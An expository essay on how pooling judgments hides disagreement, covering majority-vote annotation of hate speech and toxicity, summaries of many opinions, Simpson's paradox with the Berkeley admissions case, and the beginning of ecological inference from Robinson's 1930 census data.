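*SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) describes a dataset of tweets in which researchers assigned a likely reason to each disagreement. Carelessness accounted for less than 1%, missing information for about 15%, ambiguous text for 20% and subjective judgment for over 65%. These reasons are guesses about what other people were thinking, but majority voting would mainly remove mistakes only if carelessness were far more common than this.

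### Hateful or merely offensive

HateXplain is a public collection of 20,148 posts, each of which three crowdworkers labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, the workers disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they split between "hateful" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal".

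Muhumuza and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between the two labels. The figure is less striking than it sounds, because at least one worker chose "normal" on the other 57% of contested posts. Workers also disagreed about 68% of the posts labeled "offensive", compared with 51% of the hateful posts and 36% of the normal ones. One would expect this, because "offensive" is the middle category, with a boundary on each side.

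The workers also highlighted the words that justified their labels, and these highlights are better evidence that their standards differed. When two workers split between "hateful" and "offensive", they usually highlighted much the same words. In 58% of these pairs, the words that both highlighted made up more than half of all the words that either highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. On average, pairs who disagreed overlapped as much as pairs who agreed. Misreading is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the splits, although one label per worker can't show whether the worker would choose it again.

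Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three versions of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The first learned the majority label, and the second learned the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 workers and averaged these outputs to reach an answer.

| | Majority label | Vote shares | One output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
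| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on contested "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive boundary | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Overall accuracy was 69%, but it differed by at least 22 points between unanimous and contested posts. The model trained on majority labels was the most confident in its wrong answers at the boundary. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training can't recover what the majority vote discards, so the problem has to be solved when people write the labels.

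That conclusion is too strong, because they seem to have scored all three models against the majority label. When three random judges split on the earlier post, which 60% of judges consider offensive and 40% hateful, the majority label is "offensive" only 60% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the majority view of the entire pool would score just 60% on such posts, barely more than the 58% that the first two models achieved. Much of the gap may come from labels that depended on which three workers happened to see the post.

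The third model doesn't solve the problem either because, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, averaging its outputs combines the workers' views again and can hide a minority view that the model had learned. They didn't test jury learning, in which a user decides how much weight each demographic group gets, because HateXplain doesn't record the workers' demographics.

They recommend replacing the labels with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, sending uncertain posts to a person, and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts attack. They acknowledge that the last proposal would expose people to abuse aimed at them, and say it requires fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support. A scale would record small differences more accurately, but a moderator deciding whether to keep or remove a post would still have to choose a cutoff, and the two camps may well disagree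 about where to set it.

### Grouping judges who agree

Modeling each annotator separately requires many labels per person, but some annotators supply very few. In a collection of Nigerian Pidgin posts with 11 annotators, one provided 7,982 labels and another 676. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested a compromise that models groups of like-minded annotators.

Their method first measures how often each pair of annotators agrees on the texts both have labeled, correcting for chance. A clustering algorithm uses these scores to sort the annotators into groups, usually three. Each group's label for a text is decided by majority vote, and a model learns to predict every group's labels. The final answer is the label the model predicts for most of the groups. The method needs only anonymous ID numbers to identify the annotators, so it works when nobody knows their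 age, sex or politics.

Belay and colleagues assembled 40 datasets in 18 languages, most of them African, on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Many had only as many annotators as labels per text, so the annotators could not be grouped. On the 15 datasets where grouping was possible, combining separate models of the groups beat combining separate models of individuals on 11, and beat training on majority labels also on 11. A single model with a separate output for each group often did even better.

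These comparisons use macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages performance over the labels, so a model can't do well by ignoring the rare ones. Some of the improvements are large. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the model trained on majority labels scored 23.5 and the best grouped model scored 71.8.

The baseline explains much of that improvement. A model that gives every text the most common label scores $2s/(1+s)$ on that label, where $s$ is the label's share of the texts, and zero on the others. In the Pidgin data 55% of the texts are negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would score about 23.7, almost exactly what the majority model got. The same calculation gives 26.5 for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment, where the majority model scored 26.5, and 47.5 for English hate speech, where it scored 47.4. These models had probably learned only which label was most common, so beating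 them is weak evidence about majority voting.

On the other 12 datasets, the best grouped model beat the majority model by 1 to 21 points. This still supports grouping, although the comparison uses whichever of three grouped designs scored best on each dataset. For Yoruba sentiment, the paper lists the majority model's score as 51.9 in one table and 21.9 in another, and the lower figure again matches the score of a model that always gives the most common answer.

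Even a reliable improvement wouldn't show that grouping preserves minority views, because Belay and colleagues scored the final predictions against the majority label. A model could predict a dissenting group's labels perfectly without raising its score. Belay and colleagues suggest scoring against the annotators' vote shares in future. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) proposes scoring a model's predictions for each annotator separately and then averaging the scores, so that someone who labeled 50 texts counts as much as someone who labeled 5,000.

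### Consensus in the wider literature

Munir and colleagues reviewed 346 papers that dealt substantially with annotation, selected from 30,897 that seven conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They conclude that majority voting is a main source of discrimination in datasets, because on subjective questions it replaces the judgments of smaller groups with those of the largest. Dataset builders also have a reason to remove annotators who disagree with the majority, since people treat high agreement as a sign of high quality.

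One paper in the review found that altering the makeup of a simulated jury changed 14% of its verdicts on whether comments were toxic. Another reported that annotators disagreed about up to 71% of hate speech in conflict zones until local experts discussed it. Munir and colleagues also found that many AI teams resist recruiting more diverse annotators because they fear subjective labels will make their results harder to reproduce.

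The review explains well how majority voting can go wrong, but it is not a good source on how often it does. The search terms included "positionality", "epistemic justice" and "perspectivist", which favor papers that share the review's thesis. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS supplied 16,453 of the original papers but only 18 of the final 346, partly because the researchers filtered its papers more strictly. Researchers who used majority voting without trouble would rarely have written the kind of paper the review includes.

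### Rescoring a model against individual judges

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score a model against individual annotators instead of majority labels. The method estimates what share of annotators would agree with each of the model's decisions, after removing the annotators' slips. It assumes that everyone has a "primary label" for each case, which is the answer they would give most often if they judged the case many times without remembering their earlier answers.

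Their main example is the Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each of which between four and ten people rated as toxic or not. The method has four steps:

1. **Estimate how often people slip.** Let $p$ be the chance that an answer differs from the person's primary label. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question twice contradicts themselves if exactly one answer is a slip, which happens with probability $r = 2p(1-p)$. Solving for $p$ gives $p = (1-\sqrt{1-2r})/2$. The Jigsaw data contain about 100,000 repeated ratings. On closely divided comments, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $p$ is about 17.6%.
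2. **Correct the vote.** Slips make a vote look closer than it is. If a share $q$ of the annotators gave an answer, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is $(q-p)/(1-2p)$, or zero if that is negative. A 6–4 vote for "toxic" becomes roughly 65% to 35%.
3. **Draw new labels.** The method draws about ten labels at random from the corrected shares. For this comment, six or seven of them would typically be "toxic".
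4. **Score the model.** The method compares the model's one answer with each of the ten labels, using any ordinary measure of performance.

If $p$ is zero, the method counts every dissenting vote as a real opinion. If $p$ is larger than the dissenting share, the dissent disappears, as it does in a majority vote.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer. Ordinary scoring would call this model perfect.

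| Task | Measure | Scored against the majority | Scored against individuals, slips removed | Scored against individuals, slips included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | AUC | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Credibility of news articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% | 49.1% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Objects in photographs | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |

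A real toxicity model's AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726, and its recall, the share of "toxic" labels it matched, fell from 83% to 50%. The "toxic" labels it missed often came from people who had been outvoted.

The imaginary model's accuracy is the best that any model could achieve, but its AUC is not, although Gordon and colleagues describe both as the best possible. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, so a model that ranked comments by the share of people who consider them toxic could score higher than one that only answers yes or no.

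They checked the method on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times, treating each person's most common answer as their primary label. The method brought the estimated accuracy 27% closer to the correct figure and the AUC 36% closer, which improved on the raw votes but left most of the error. When a dataset has no repeated ratings, the method has to use how well similar annotators predict one another to guess how often people depart from their own primary label. On the adult-content data, where both approaches were possible, the guess was 22.6%, while the repeated ratings gave 5.4%. The figures for credibility, photographs and word meanings rest on such guesses, so they are much less certain than the table suggests.

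The method may also penalize models too heavily, because a person can prefer one answer and still accept another. Papenmeier and colleagues asked 225 people to judge how accurate an invented classifier was at sorting sentences about laptops and jackets. Three of the classifiers were each right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on sentences that were easy for people to classify, one on difficult sentences and one on impossible ones. The classifier seemed more accurate when the sentences it got wrong were harder. A wrong answer on a contested case therefore probably bothers users less than one on an obvious case, but the method counts both as full errors for anyone who disagrees.

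### Summaries of many opinions

A written summary also combines many judges' views into one answer, but without a vote count. Interest in machine-written summaries comes partly from politics. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while a language model can cheaply condense thousands of contributions. They add that it is difficult to do this without losing minority views.

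*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (October 2025) measures how much representation those views lose in summaries. The researchers collected opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping, health insurance and refugees, and had 18 language models summarize them. They then asked another 4,500 participants to write their own opinion and rate from 1 to 5 how well a summary reflected it. They used these ratings to train a small model that takes an opinion and a summary and predicts a score on a scale from 0 to 1, where one rating point equals 0.125.

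To study minority views more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority views in two ways. First, they counted participants who said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Second, they used software that turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, sorted the answers by stance or topic, and flagged those most isolated from similar answers. On tariffs, it flagged the most unusual tenth of each camp, 108 answers in all.

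Both kinds of minority got lower scores. For people who said they were in the minority, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For unusual answers, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the second method found an average gap of 0.036, and all 18 models had gaps between 0.031 and 0.040. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of 0.001, so the result isn't due to chance.

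A gap of 0.036 is about three tenths of a rating point, and about half the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, so choosing a better model may not solve the problem. The summaries also stopped improving once the models had read about 100 opinions. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. The scoring model's predictions correlated only about 0.48 with people's ratings, although the figure for the best general-purpose language model was just 0.20. Random errors in individual scores would mostly cancel out over hundreds of opinions. But if the scoring model gives unusual opinions low scores whatever the summary contains, that bias would produce the same gap, and comparing random groups can't rule it out.

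The two methods also found mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. Many of those who said they were in the minority held common views, such as being unsure what tariffs would do. The software picked out someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 answers can leave out that use of AI without misleading anyone. Because the software looked for unusual answers within each side of the tariff question, it found people with unusual reasons, not people on the minority side. Leaving out the minority side would do much more harm, and the study doesn't measure that directly.

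A summary can also represent everyone and still hide a disagreement. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) makes this point about statements that language models write for political parties. Each faction may recognize its own concerns in the statement, while voters can't see that the factions disagree. For example, "residents want safer streets and convenient parking" would satisfy both sides of a dispute over replacing parking spaces with a bicycle lane, without mentioning the dispute.

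One solution is to combine the opinions before a language model writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this on film reviews. About 40% of the films had critics who directly contradicted one another on at least one aspect. First, a language model records whether each critic liked the plot, the script, the performances and four other aspects. A formula then finds the set of verdicts closest overall to those of the critics, and a language model turns that set into prose. With the formula, all the models handled disagreement well. Some strong models, including GPT-5, also did so without it, but others did badly.

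The formula makes the process more predictable, but it doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If it adds up the distances to each critic, and any combination of verdicts is allowed, the closest set is the majority's verdict on each aspect. The result would then leave out two critics in five who hated the script, as any majority vote would. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) instead controls which opinions the language model reads, so that the selection has the same mix of views as the whole collection, though the model can still leave the minority's views out of its summary.

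### Preference data

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between two answers. They pool these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. If 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, the short answers get the higher score, and enough training will make the language model write short answers for everyone. Muhumuza and colleagues suspect that this makes models overconfident on contested questions, as in their hate-speech experiment, but they haven't tested this hypothesis. Pooling can also exaggerate how strong a preference is. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), a study of AI in the design of public space, reports 2,100 comparisons between a model tuned on people's preferences and the original. People preferred the tuned model 700 times and the original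 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Leaving out the neutral comparisons would give the tuned model a 70% win rate, although people preferred it in only a third of all comparisons.

### What to report

Someone who has collected many judgments can report them in several ways. The table's example is the post that 60% of judges consider offensive and 40% hateful, with the added assumption that the judges' age explains part of the split.

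| Output | Example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| One label | "Offensive" | Whether anyone disagreed |
| A distribution | "60% offensive, 40% hateful" | Who disagreed, and why |
| Labels by subgroup | "Under 30: hateful. Over 30: offensive" | How divided each subgroup is |
| A summary with dissent | "Most judges found the post offensive. Others found it hateful because it calls for a group's exclusion." | How large the minority is, unless the summary includes a count |

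Reporting the distribution of votes is usually the easiest improvement, because the builder already has the votes. But a decision is still necessary. Gordon and colleagues point out that a website must either delete a comment or leave it up, and that even a model that predicts the distribution perfectly will make decisions that many people reject. The website can still use the distribution to choose which decisions a person should review.

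Labels by subgroup are more useful when the people affected differ from the average judge, but they require information about the judges that many datasets lack. They also split the votes into smaller groups, and a "group opinion" based on two or three people may only reflect their personal views.

Written dissent takes the most work, so it needs a rule about which objections to include. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for writing the principles that govern AI models, would record a minority version beside the main text, with equal standing, only if people still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion and the disagreement follows social position. The same people would draft both versions, and the minority version could later become the main one, as a judge's dissenting opinion sometimes does. This strict rule would keep out objections that come from a simple misunderstanding.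 But it would also exclude a thoughtful minority just because its members are spread evenly across society, which seems a poor reason.

### When there is a right answer

One objection is that many questions have a right answer. A radiologist who misses a fracture has made a mistake, and recording it as a minority view would mislead people. Gordon and colleagues' results support this objection for some tasks. When people answered questions such as whether "java" meant coffee or a programming language, scoring against individuals' answers lowered the imaginary model's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a majority vote loses almost nothing on tasks like these.

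*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) replies that people disagree even about seemingly objective tasks, because of differences between annotators, unclear data or missing context. They do, but their disagreement doesn't show that such tasks have several right answers. If a photograph is too blurry to show whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the animal is still one or the other. The useful response is to find a better photograph or report that the judges couldn't tell.

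The majority can be wrong even when a question has a right answer. If nearly all the judges overlook the same disease, the few who notice it are right, and deleting their votes removes the only sign of a problem. Dissenting votes are therefore worth keeping even when they are usually mistaken.

It is also hard to correct a model's score for mistakes in the labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives an example in which 10% of the labels are wrong. A perfect model would match 90% of the labels, but so would a model that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of the cases. An analyst who assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the judges' could therefore conclude that the second model is perfect. A model that learned from those judges is likely to share some of their mistakes.

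## Comparing groups by their pooled rates

A pooled rate hides differences among the cases behind it, and those differences can reverse a comparison between two groups. In Simpson's paradox, one group has the higher rate overall but the other has the higher rate in every subgroup. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of people with known infections died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was higher in China. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) introduces the problem with this example. Edward Simpson described the paradox in 1951, about fifty years after Karl Pearson and Udny Yule noticed similar effects.

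### How the result can reverse

Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, gives an invented example of 80 patients, half of whom took a drug:

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Men who recovered | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women who recovered | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All who recovered | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Overall, the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher among patients who took the drug than among those who didn't. But when men and women were compared separately, the rate in each group was 10 points lower among those who took it.

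This can happen because a pooled rate is a weighted average of the subgroup rates, and each group has its own weights. Let $w_{1s}$ be the share of group 1 that belongs to subgroup $s$, and $r_{1s}$ the rate in that subgroup, with $w_{2s}$ and $r_{2s}$ the same for group 2. The pooled rates are

$$R_1 = \sum_s w_{1s}\,r_{1s}, \qquad R_2 = \sum_s w_{2s}\,r_{2s}.$$

With the drug, the pooled rate is $0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 50\%$. Without it, the rate is $0.25 \times 70\% + 0.75 \times 30\% = 40\%$. Three quarters of the patients who took the drug were men, and men recovered more often whether they took it or not.

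No reversal can occur if the two groups have the same weights. Call the common weights $w_s$. Then

$$R_1 - R_2 = \sum_s w_s\,(r_{1s} - r_{2s}).$$

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If group 1 has the lower rate in every subgroup, every difference in brackets is negative, so the sum is negative and group 1 also has the lower pooled rate. In Pearl's example, using any one set of weights for both groups would make the pooled rate exactly 10 points lower for patients who took the drug than for those who didn't.

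When the weights differ, the gap has two parts:

$$R_1 - R_2 = \sum_s w_{1s}(r_{1s} - r_{2s}) + \sum_s (w_{1s} - w_{2s})\,r_{2s}.$$

The first part comes from differences within subgroups and the second from the different mix of subgroups. With the drug as group 1, the first part is −10 points and the second is +20, so the drug leads by 10 points overall.

A reversal therefore requires the groups to have different mixes and the subgroups to have different rates. A large randomized trial prevents it because chance gives both sides about the same mix. It also can't happen if the lowest subgroup rate in one group is higher than the highest in the other, since a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of random tables showed a reversal. That is only a rough guide to real data,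 which aren't random and which a researcher can divide in many ways.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The most famous example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For the fall of 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) analyzed the 12,763 applications, 8,442 from men and 4,321 from women. If men and women had been admitted at the same rate, Berkeley would have admitted 277 more women than it did.

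Individual departments made most of these decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible for the shortfall of 277 women. They set aside 16 of the 101 departments, which either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, by 26 in total, and six had admitted significantly fewer men than expected, by 64. Bickel and colleagues wrote that "so large a deficit ought not simply to disappear," but the shortfall of women in those four departments was much smaller than 277.

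The apparent bias against women disappeared because men and women had applied to different departments. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of the applicants to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted more women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues therefore calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted women at the same rate as its applicants as a whole. The total was 1,433, but the departments had admitted 1,493. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a thousand. For each of the four previous years, the same calculation gave a difference small enough to be due to chance.

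Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, list the figures for the six largest departments, which received just over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
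| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. The reversal isn't complete, because men had a higher admission rate than women in departments C and E.

### Did Berkeley discriminate?

Bickel and colleagues defined bias as a statistical link between an applicant's sex and the admissions decision, and discrimination as letting sex influence that decision when it had no bearing on the applicant's qualifications. Splitting the figures by department removes the apparent evidence that Berkeley's departments, taken together, preferred men. Bickel and colleagues thought federal agencies might have felt justified in withholding research money because of the pooled figures.

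But splitting the rates by department doesn't prove that the departments were fair. That conclusion relies on the assumption that the men and women who applied to a department were equally qualified, which Bickel and colleagues considered too difficult to test. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been much stronger candidates than the 825 men. If so, the department could have discriminated against women while admitting 82% of them.

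The campus total can also hide opposite imbalances in different departments, because an excess of women in one cancels a shortage in another. When Bickel and colleagues combined five years of data, they found one department that had admitted 16 fewer women than expected, a shortfall of 29%, and another that had admitted 40 fewer, a shortfall of 7%. Two others had together admitted 50 fewer men than expected. Even these figures don't establish discrimination. One of the shortfalls of women probably arose because the department had recruited more minority students, most of whom were men.

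Comparing men and women within departments also takes as given which departments they applied to. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded, poorly funded fields. The departments that were easier to get into tended to require more mathematics, which fewer women had studied. Departmental admission rates can't show whether the university should have paid for more places in English.

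### When splitting misleads

Pearl argues that an analyst should split the data in some cases and pool it in others, even when the numbers are the same, because the right comparison depends on what caused them. The Berkeley case is therefore not a reason to always split the data.

Suppose the rows for men and women in the drug example instead describe patients whose blood pressure was low or high after treatment. The drug lowers blood pressure, and doctors chose at random who would take it. Thirty of the 40 patients who took it ended up with low blood pressure, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't. Comparing patients with the same blood pressure would leave out the drug's main benefit.

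In this version, the 20 points from the different mix are part of what the drug does. The simplest explanation for the other −10 points is a harmful side effect. On balance the drug raises the recovery rate by 10 points, so a doctor should prescribe it. In the original version, the drug couldn't have changed anyone's sex, and the 20 points came from men being more likely to take it. If the patients who took it didn't differ from the others in any other way, the drug harms both men and women, so a doctor shouldn't prescribe it. Every number is the same in both versions, so you can't tell them apart by any calculation from the table.

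Analysts can use Pearl's back-door criterion to decide whether splitting the cases by a variable will give the effect of a treatment. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then look for paths that connect the treatment to the outcome but begin with an arrow into the treatment. These paths create an association that the treatment didn't cause. Splitting by a variable is right if it blocks all of these paths and the treatment doesn't affect the variable. In the original example, sex meets the criterion because it influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, but blood pressure doesn't because the drug changed it.

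Splitting patients only by things that happened before the treatment can still mislead. Suppose one hidden cause affects both a pre-treatment test result and who gets treated, while another affects both the test result and who recovers. The two causes may be unrelated among patients in general but related among patients with the same test result. Splitting by the result would then create a misleading link between treatment and recovery. Sometimes neither the pooled nor the split comparison is right, because an important cause is missing from the data.

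Splitting real data into groups can mislead, as American test scores show. Between 1992 and 2002, average verbal scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, fell at every level of high-school grades, for example from 619 to 607 among A+ students and from 434 to 424 among C students. Yet the overall average rose, from 501 to 516 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, or from about 503 to 507 when calculated from its figures for each grade level. Meanwhile, the share of students with grades of A− or better grew from 31% to 41%. If teachers give the best B students an A− instead, the average can fall in both groups although no student has done worse. Comparing students with the same grades would therefore exaggerate any decline.

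At Berkeley, an applicant's sex may have influenced which department they chose, just as the drug influenced blood pressure. If so, under the back-door criterion, researchers should not split by department when measuring the whole effect of sex on admission. But Bickel and colleagues wanted to know whether departments treated male and female applicants differently. Splitting by department suits that question because it leaves out the effect of sex on where people applied.

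### When nobody knows the causes

Pearl's answer depends on causal knowledge that people often don't have. A newspaper reader comparing two hospitals doesn't know everything that influenced which patients went to which hospital, and the hospitals may not know either. Pearl acknowledges that another variable could reverse any result. For example, students who smoke might have higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income. *Scientific Misunderstanding* (2026) makes the related point that researchers can't use a statistical model alone to choose between explanations of its results, so they must rely on knowledge from outside it.

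This seriously limits what anyone can conclude about causes, but it doesn't justify always splitting, which also relies on a causal assumption. Some questions don't require causal knowledge. Suppose someone picks one of Pearl's 80 patients at random and reveals only that the patient took the drug. The best estimate of the chance that this patient recovered is the pooled rate, 50%, whatever caused that rate.

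A reader can standardize the two groups' rates by weighting the subgroups the same way in both. In the original drug example, men and women each make up half of the 80 patients, and weighting them equally gives recovery rates of 40% with the drug and 50% without it. If the example meets the back-door criterion, these rates estimate what would happen if all the patients took the drug or if none did. Even if it doesn't, they show how much of the gap between the pooled rates depends on the mix of men and women in each group.

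Soetewey (2026), in *Why the overall rate can flip*, standardized the rates for Berkeley's six largest departments in four ways. The last column gives the question that each comparison answers:

| Weights | Men | Women | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 44.5% | 30.4% | What share of the men and women who applied got in? |
| The men's | 44.5% | 51.6% | What if women had applied to the same departments as men? |
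| The women's | 30.2% | 30.4% | What if men had applied to the same departments as women? |
| All applicants' | 38.7% | 43.0% | What if both had applied in the proportions of all applicants? |
| Equal | 38.1% | 41.7% | What was the average rate across departments? |

The "what if" answers assume that each department's rates would stay the same, which is unrealistic. If women had applied to the departments in the same proportions as men, department A would have received about five times as many applications from women, and it might not have had room to admit 82% of them.

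Freedman and colleagues used the weights for all applicants and concluded that any bias seemed to be against men. Soetewey shows that department A accounts for 4.2 points of the 4.3-point gap in standardized rates. In the other five departments combined, the standardized rates are 32.7% for men and 32.8% for women. A single standardized rate can therefore hide differences between subgroups, as a pooled rate does, so it's worth publishing the subgroup rates too.

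The best weights depend on who will use the result. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) examines a ranking of language models in which none of the eight Claude models was in the top 20 overall, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Someone who mainly analyzes data should give those tasks more weight than the overall ranking does.

Standardizing can also change a comparison greatly without reversing it. In *All-cause mortality following internal fixation for isolated fractures in non-polytrauma admissions* (2026), 27% of patients who had surgery for a broken thigh bone died within a year, compared with 6% of those who had surgery for a broken upper arm. Adjusted to a common mix of patients, the rates were 11% and 10%. The researchers warn that differences they didn't measure, such as the complexity of the fracture, may still affect the adjusted rates. A hospital planning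 care for its thigh-fracture patients should expect a rate of about 27%, because the 11% is for a different mix of patients.

Reporting both kinds of rate is most useful when the writer also states which question each one answers. In *There is no such thing as “the association”* (2026), a post on the statistics blog The 100% CI, Julia Rohrer complains that research papers often disguise a causal claim as talk of "the association" between two things. "Women were less likely to get in" and "departments preferred men" are different claims, and the Berkeley data support only the first.

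### Checking a reported comparison

The first step is to look for subgroups that could matter because they probably have different rates and make up different shares of the two groups. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from Irish loan applications. Overall, lenders approved 22.22% of loans for moving and 20.00% of loans for houses. But in four of the five regions, house loans had the higher approval rate, and in the fifth, Leinster, both rates were 50%.

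Yang and colleagues describe this as a reversal in every region, overlooking the tie. *The GAB-A* (2026), a study of gender stereotypes among adolescents, similarly calls a result a textbook example of Simpson's paradox, although it reversed only among boys. Such results can still be important, but a reader should check each subgroup before accepting the label.

The next step is to find out how many cases each subgroup contains. Moving loans could have the higher approval rate overall only if a larger share of them were in regions where lenders approved loans more readily. The numbers may also be tiny, since the percentages for moving loans would fit as few as 18 applications, four of them approved. In that case, one more rejection would have removed the paradox by putting moving loans behind house loans overall.

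The last step is to check whether the difference in mix is large enough to reverse the result. With two subgroups, a rough test is to multiply the difference in the groups' shares by the difference between the subgroup rates. If the product is larger than the overall gap, the mix could account for all of it. In Soetewey's example, one group has a 2-point advantage in both an easy department and a hard one, and the departments' admission rates differ by 50 points. That group falls behind overall if the percentage of its applications that go to the hard department is more than 4 points higher than the other group's.

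The same test works for averages. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes Canadian data from the 1970s in which English-speaking families had 1.95 children on average and French-speaking families had 1.85, a gap of 0.10. But 85% of the French-speaking families lived in Quebec, compared with 6% of the English-speaking ones, and English-speaking families in Quebec had 0.33 fewer children than those elsewhere. Multiplying the difference in the Quebec shares (0.79) by 0.33 gives 0.26, which is more than enough to reverse the gap. French-speaking families had more children both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97).

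A reader who doesn't know the subgroup rates can still rule out some reversals. Two rates can't differ by more than 100 points, so dividing the cases into two subgroups can't reverse a 14-point gap between two groups unless the share of cases in each subgroup differs between the groups by more than 14 points. If 40% of one hospital's patients are over 70 and 45% of another's are, dividing patients at that age can't reverse a 14-point difference in survival rates. Dividing them by how ill they were still might.

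## Estimating what happens inside a group from its totals

Bickel and colleagues could compare men and women within departments because Berkeley had recorded each applicant's sex, department and result together. Often such facts are kept in separate records. An election office reports how each precinct voted and the census reports the precinct's racial makeup, but ballots are secret, so nobody records how the precinct's Black and White residents voted. Ecological inference is the attempt to estimate such breakdowns from the totals. "Ecological" refers here to the study of areas, though the groups can be anything with known totals.

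Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) showed that estimates of what happens inside a group can be badly wrong when they are based only on whether areas with more of one type of person also have more of some outcome.

### Robinson's correlations

Robinson used 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over. For individuals, the table gives the correlation between belonging to a group and being illiterate. Across the 48 states and across the Census Bureau's nine divisions, it gives the correlation between the group's share of the population and the illiteracy rate.

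| | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Foreign-born and illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people and 3% of White people were illiterate. Despite this large difference, the correlation among individuals is low because most Black people could read and 61% of illiterate people were White. Someone who saw only the group-level correlation of 0.946 might think that race almost determined literacy.

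For foreign birth, the correlation across divisions even has the wrong sign. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States, yet divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy. This can happen only if people of the same origin were, on average, more literate in those divisions than elsewhere.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring facts about individuals from a pattern among groups. Robinson didn't use the term, which dates from 1958 according to *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*.

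The totals allow such mistakes because they leave the cells of the table open. These are the totals for New England:

| | Black | White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | ? | ? | 244,000 |
| Literate | ? | ? | 6,458,000 |
| Total | 76,000 | 6,626,000 | 6,702,000 |

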